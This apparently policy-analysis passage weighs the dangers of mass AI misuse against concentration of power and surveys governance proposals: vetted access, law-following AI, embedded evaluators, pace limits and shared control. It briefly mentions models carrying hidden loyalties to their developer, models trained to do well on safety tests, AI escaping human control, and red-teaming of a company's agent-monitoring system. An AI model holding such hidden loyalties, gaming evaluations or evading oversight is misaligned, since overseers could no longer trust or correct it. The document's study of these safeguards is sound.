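The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Most of the public's protection would come from clean air, vaccines and checks on DNA orders, and none of these requires everyone to have an AI that can help design a pathogen. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release then adds more for adversaries (0.68) than for defenders (0.61). The gatekeeper also gains less from a monopoly in biology, because a contagious disease is a poor tool for ruling people and could infect the ruler's own supporters.

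Restricting access to the most persuasive models could easily make things worse. The providers of popular assistants already have the audience that most campaigns lack. If they were also the only ones who could use these models, opposing campaigns would find it even harder to answer the providers.

These differences favour restricting some topics rather than whole models. The provider of a hosted model can do this by refusing questions about dangerous pathogens while helping with software repairs. A developer that publishes weights has much less choice, because the same download contains the model's skills in all three fields.

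### Where AI leaders stand

Sam Altman of OpenAI has criticised both extremes. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an August interview in which Altman worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI. He thought fear of AI escaping human control could help bring this about by persuading people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more government regulation, but Altman did not name him.

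In October, Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce safety standards. In another, the main laboratories would merge or pool their work, as European countries do in particle physics at CERN. In the third, one company would build AI that improved itself, use the resulting wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power, and "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI). Altman said of this outcome, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

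龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that Altman preferred the international body but also told staff that OpenAI could not risk giving ground to competitors. Many companies could keep developing AI under such a body, so it would concentrate power less than a merger would. But the body would need the authority to inspect companies and stop them, and somebody would have to control the inspectors.

Later that month, in an interview that Cheeky Pint published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman said he preferred "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly more intelligent system, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. He argued that society is robust because many people keep one another in check, and he hoped AIs could do the same. But the number of AIs matters less than the number of people who control them. If a trillion copies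 ran on three companies' servers, all the copies at each company could share the same rules and perhaps the same faults.

TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that by November Altman was describing fears that humanity might lose control to AI, or that one person, company or country might become far too powerful. Losing control to AI differs from mass misuse by people, although both can be reasons to restrict access.

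龙 reports that Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model in some circumstances. The bill would apply if AI could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected that such rules would burden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules to their own advantage.

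Each of these positions to some extent suits the company that holds it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so rules that hold back free rivals could help them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more people do. The companies' statements are therefore poor evidence about which danger is greater, though their interests don't make any of them wrong.

### What 272 experts expected

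A Delphi study offers a larger and less partisan set of opinions. In such a study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts this way, over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

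| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Experts naming it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The experts saw the two dangers as almost equally serious. The three-point gap in the second row is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals are 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. The experts' opinions also varied widely, and each danger was among the top three concerns of less than a third of the panel.

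The study divided persuasion among several risks, so it is harder to find in the results. About 22% of the experts put deliberate disinformation and influence among their top three concerns, and nearly as many chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. The study also counted persuasion among the "dangerous capabilities" of AI systems, a broad category given a 21.5% chance of catastrophe.

These figures describe expert belief, and their broad definitions make them hard to apply to the worst cases. A single very costly cyberattack could pass the $100 billion threshold without threatening civilisation. "Power centralisation" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is far less severe than rule by a few people whom nobody can check.

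Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts whether reducing one danger would increase the other. The experts gave both dangers lower probabilities when they imagined that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. But those efforts were left undefined, so an expert could have imagined strict limits on access when rating weapons and strong competition law when rating power. The experts also assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, the groups most likely to control access.

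## Arrangements that aim to avoid both dangers

Most concrete proposals for reducing both dangers would change who may use a model, who controls its behaviour, how fast developers build the next one, or who shares in the gains. Nearly all need an enforcer, which can itself become a danger.

### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is a working example of vetted access, in which approved organisations get a hosted model with fewer refusals. Vetting keeps out most attackers, but it limits the provider's own power only if the approved organisations are independent enough to check what the provider does.

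Adding groups makes misuse more likely, but also makes it more likely that someone notices a loyalty the developer has hidden in the model. As an invented example, suppose each group has a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account and a 30% chance of noticing a hidden loyalty. Going from one group to five raises the chance of misuse from 2% to about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵), and the chance that somebody notices from 30% to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The 83% assumes that the groups notice independently, but groups that share funders and methods would tend to miss the same things. The trade-off looks good for software tools and much less good for a model that could help start a pandemic.

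At present the provider decides who qualifies. A public licensing body, whose decisions applicants could appeal, could decide instead, though the government running it might favour its allies.

Early access for defenders gives selected users a head start before general release, which helps only if they finish their work before attackers find a substitute. Partners in Project Glasswing had nearly five months before anyone could download a comparable model, and Z.ai's partners had two weeks. In biology, even five months may be too short. International health bodies aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic virus, but the 100 days can't begin until someone has made the virus. The developer has to restrict access during the early-access period, and a rival can end the head start at any time by publishing an equivalent model. The chosen partners, often large companies,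 also gain an advantage over everyone else.

Cotra is more worried about a company that keeps its best model for itself. She proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Rivals could then use the leader's model for research as soon as the leader's own staff could, so a short lead would be less likely to grow into an overwhelming one.

Cotra also considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to do and would make AI takeover more likely, since a closer race leaves less time to make models safe. Her own rule partly shares this drawback, because selling the leader's model to its rivals would also make the race closer.

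The proposal doesn't settle which version a company must sell. If staff use a model without safeguards and the public gets one that refuses questions about viruses, the public still can't do everything the staff can. If the company has to sell the unrestricted version, attackers can buy it. A narrower rule that required the company to offer the staff version to every vetted buyer might work better. Either rule needs someone inside the company who can see which models the staff are using. Under both rules, buyers would still have fewer chips than the company, so they would get less work out of the same model.

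### A model that helps with both vaccines and weapons

Suppose a developer trains a model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its ability to escape immunity. Vaccine designers could use it to choose targets that will still work after the virus mutates, but someone making a weapon could use it to look for changes that defeat existing vaccines. The table shows what four users could do under each arrangement.

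| Arrangement | University | Poor country's health ministry | Developer's chief executive | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Its virologists get full use after an application | Can apply, but may lack the credentials or money | Uses everything and can turn others away | Gets refusals, unless he works for an approved group |
| Early access for defenders | Gets full use early if chosen | Probably waits for general release | Uses it first and picks the partners | Waits, then gets whatever the public gets |
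| Sale to all, with refusals | Gets general help, but virology needs an exemption | The same, if it can pay | Has no secret model, but may keep an unfiltered version | Gets general help and tries to disguise dangerous questions |
| Sale to all, without refusals | Gets full use | Gets full use, if it can pay | Has no special version, only more chips | Gets full use until the provider notices |
| Published weights | Runs and adapts its own copy | Runs a copy if it has a server and staff | Cannot cut anyone off | Runs a private copy that nobody monitors |

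The health ministry does worst under the arrangements that protect best against attackers. Vetting favors institutions that already have accredited laboratories and foreign partners. An approved ministry could also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct, as foreign users of two Anthropic models did in June 2026. A regional laboratory could apply on behalf of several ministries, which would spread the cost of the application and give the provider one well-run institution to check. A joint application would not help much if the provider's government barred all foreigners.

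In every row, the attacker still needs skill, materials and a laboratory, and suppliers could still screen DNA orders. The unrestricted rows are therefore less alarming if the attacker is a beginner than if they are a trained biologist.

Vetted access seems the best of the five arrangements for this model, because relatively few specialists need its dangerous capabilities to protect everyone else. But vetting doesn't limit the chief executive, who can use the full model for any purpose the staff will go along with. Limiting the executive requires some control over the model or the company.

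### Training models to obey the law

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a fuller proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, in which AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law on human agents, under which an employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders has still broken the law, so a boss cannot escape the law just by delegating. An AI system that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle.

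*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to serve its user faithfully except where that would be illegal. Its example is a shopping assistant that a platform has told to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The law does not let human agents secretly profit this way. The same duty would forbid an assistant from quietly tilting its political advice towards its developer's interests, even though ordinary criminal law might allow this.

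Existing laws may not suit AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when people do them could be damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to define for an AI system.

To follow the law, the vaccine model would also have to guess its users' intent from their requests. The international ban on biological weapons allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on why someone does it.

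Law-following AI would be most useful against an openly illegal seizure of power, such as an order to arrest the legislature. It would be much weaker against a ruler who changed the law first, and in a dictatorship it would enforce repressive laws more reliably than human police do. During a disputed election, a model might also have to determine which of two people had the legal authority to give orders. Legislators would have to require that models be trained to follow the law, and outside testers would have to check that they do, since a model's own assurance that it obeys the law would not rule out a hidden loyalty.

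### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

An ordinary audit compares a company's records and practices with a standard. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A yearly audit can catch a company that ignores its published plan, but it is less likely to catch a new model that staff started using a week earlier.

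Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Nuclear power, banking and meat production have long had on-site inspectors. METR ran the first trial at an AI company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a second case, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

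Anthropic began a continuing arrangement with the evaluator METR in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

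Before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

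The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, as it did over the company's early warning threshold, but it couldn't have stopped Anthropic from training or using the model. There were also only six evaluators for about 5,300 employees. Bank examiners may be outnumbered too, but their requests are backed by law.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. More staff and legal powers would not solve this problem. She thinks evaluators have a valuable role but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety may be premature. An evaluator can confirm that a company waited two weeks before using a model, but confirming that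 the model is safe is harder, and a confident report could reassure people more than it should.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a published reply from the company. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government agency if the company's own oversight failed. This could lower both dangers, since evaluators could check the security of the weights and look for hidden loyalties. But more people would learn valuable secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they may take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor.

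### Shared control of a few systems

Even if a few AI systems became far stronger than the rest, many people could share control of them. A legislature might set the rules the systems follow, courts might hear complaints, and no single office could change a system's instructions on its own.

Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and any change needs three of the keys. If a would-be ruler has a 10% chance of capturing each body, and these chances are independent, the chance of capturing at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one body were in charge. But a party that appointed the members of all five could capture them together, and the extra keys would then add no protection. This arrangement keeps dangerous capabilities scarce, but anyone who did take over the controls would have close to total power.

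Sharing control between countries is harder. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage the world's most dangerous nuclear materials and plants. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. A country behind in AI would have the same objection to a similar plan.

The bodies now under discussion are much weaker. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. President Trump has suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but has not said who would sit on it or what powers it would have. Most countries have no part in either plan.

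### Limits on the pace

Slowing AI development would give defenders, evaluators and legislators more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a law that would slow the leading companies down, but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely.

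Under the law described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or further training. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a "speed limit" to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and some limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

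One form of speed limit is a waiting period, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait has little effect when progress is slow but a large effect when it is fast. The table assumes that each generation of models needs the previous one's help.

| Days to build each generation | Generations a year without a wait | Generations a year with a 90-day wait |
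|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 37 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however quickly AI could do the research. It would also shrink the advantage of a lead. At 30 days per generation, a company four months ahead is four generations ahead. Adding the wait would cut that lead to one generation. But researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than the table shows.

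Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. By the same arithmetic, that would still allow up to 26 generations a year. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A six-week delay would give up about a third of a four-month lead.

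Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

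Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. The score takes little computation and covers many subjects at once. But later training on hacking or laboratory planning can make a model much better at those tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore miss the capabilities that matter most for both dangers. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

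Under Amodei's plan, at least, the government would enforce the rules. He argues that voluntary rules are not enough because one company that broke them could put the public at risk. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Giving officials the power to block a company's internal work would make the government more powerful too, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

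### Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) quotes critics who say a slowdown could consolidate the leading laboratories' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

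Whether a rule entrenches the leading companies depends largely on whom it slows. A limit on only the most advanced models lets followers catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress keeps companies in their current order. Rules that impose fixed costs most clearly favour the largest companies. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million.

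Exempting models well below the frontier would remove most of that burden, but only until a follower's model became dangerous enough to need the same checks. The objection is stronger against Amodei's proposals to restrict China's access to chips and data centres and to crack down on distillation. He presents these controls as a way to slow down at home without letting China catch up, but they would also hold back the companies that publish the best open-weight models and protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

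### Sharing research, computing power and wealth

Other proposals aim to strengthen people outside the leading companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions could do frontier AI research without joining a private laboratory. It would need huge amounts of computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent, because it grew on open protocols that no company owned, even though telecom and computing firms had strong incentives to close it.

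Such a commons might protect against one of the problems Konwinski complains about. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could make a model's answers worse, without notice, when a user seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A commons with its own models would not have to rely on a company to reverse such a policy.

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards methods that the laboratories overlook. If the commons stayed some way behind the leaders, it would add little to the danger of misuse but would be a weak counterweight to them. If it caught up and published everything, its releases would need the same checks as anyone else's. Its funders would have to set those checks, and no single funder should be able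 to change them.

Countries could also acquire their own computing capacity. A poor country would probably benefit most from a shared regional centre that runs and adapts existing models, since training a frontier model costs far more. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund, partly to pool computing power for countries without enough of their own. A single server can run GLM-5.3, so even a modest centre could serve several health ministries, and no foreign company could switch it off. The centre would still depend on imported chips and on the governments that control their export. It would also let more governments use AI without a provider being able to refuse them, including governments that wanted it for surveillance.

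Giving the public a stake in AI wealth would spread its ownership. One of the more specific proposals is Altman's from 2021, which would tax large American companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, impose a similar tax on land, and distribute the proceeds to adult citizens. At its November valuation of about $1.1 trillion, Anthropic would contribute $27.5 billion a year, or roughly $100 for each of about 270 million adults. If a public fund kept the shares instead, as Norway's oil fund keeps its investments, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

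If those shares carried no votes, the fund would give citizens income but no say over the model. If they carried votes, whoever ran the fund would gain influence over the company. Either way, a government whose budget depended on AI companies' share prices might hesitate to slow those companies down. A national fund also does nothing for people in countries without AI companies. Another proposal, the windfall clause, is meant to reach them by having companies promise to give away part of any profits above a set share of world output. A company gives up little by making such a promise now, and the promise might be hard to enforce against a company rich enough to trigger it.

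### Combining the arrangements

| Arrangement | Danger it lowers most | What it may make worse | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access for several groups | Mass misuse, and rule by a few if the groups are independent | Favouritism | Providers or a licensing body |
| Early access for defenders | Mass misuse | The advantage of chosen partners | Developers, while rivals cooperate |
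| Internal models on sale to all | Rule by a few | Mass misuse, and the race between companies | Inspectors inside companies |
| Law-following AI | Illegal seizures of power | Enforcement of unjust laws | Legislators, courts and testers |
| Independent audits | Both, slightly | False reassurance | Governments that require them |
| Embedded evaluators | Both, if someone acts on their findings | Leaks and false reassurance | Companies today, perhaps the law later |
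| Shared political control | Mass misuse, and rule by a few while it holds | The damage if one group captures it | Several public bodies or states |
| Amodei's waiting period and testing | Both, by giving others time | Government power and the leaders' position | Governments |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Loss of human control, and both dangers indirectly | The leaders' position | Nobody named so far |
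| Research commons | Rule by a few | The spread of dangerous capabilities | Its funders |
| Computing capacity in more countries | Dependence on a few providers | Misuse by more governments | National governments and chip exporters |
| Public stakes in AI wealth | Concentrated ownership | Governments' reluctance to restrain AI companies | Tax authorities and fund managers |

Some of these arrangements work better together. Cotra's sales rule, law-following training and waiting periods all need someone inside the company to check them, so embedded evaluators would probably have to come first. A waiting period could also give defenders time to prepare, if vetted outsiders received the new model while the company's researchers were waiting to use it. Other arrangements conflict, since a commons that published frontier models would undermine any limit on pace, and more data centres in more countries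 would mean more places to inspect.

Most of these checks apply to companies and rely on governments to enforce them. But heads of government are involved in most of the routes to extreme power concentration that nonplus considered most likely. METR's researchers have desks at Anthropic but not at any defence ministry or intelligence agency, and a government that took over a leading laboratory could end their access the same day. To cover that case, legislators would have to require the AI systems the armed forces buy to follow the law, and give inspectors who do not answer to the head of government the right to test those systems.
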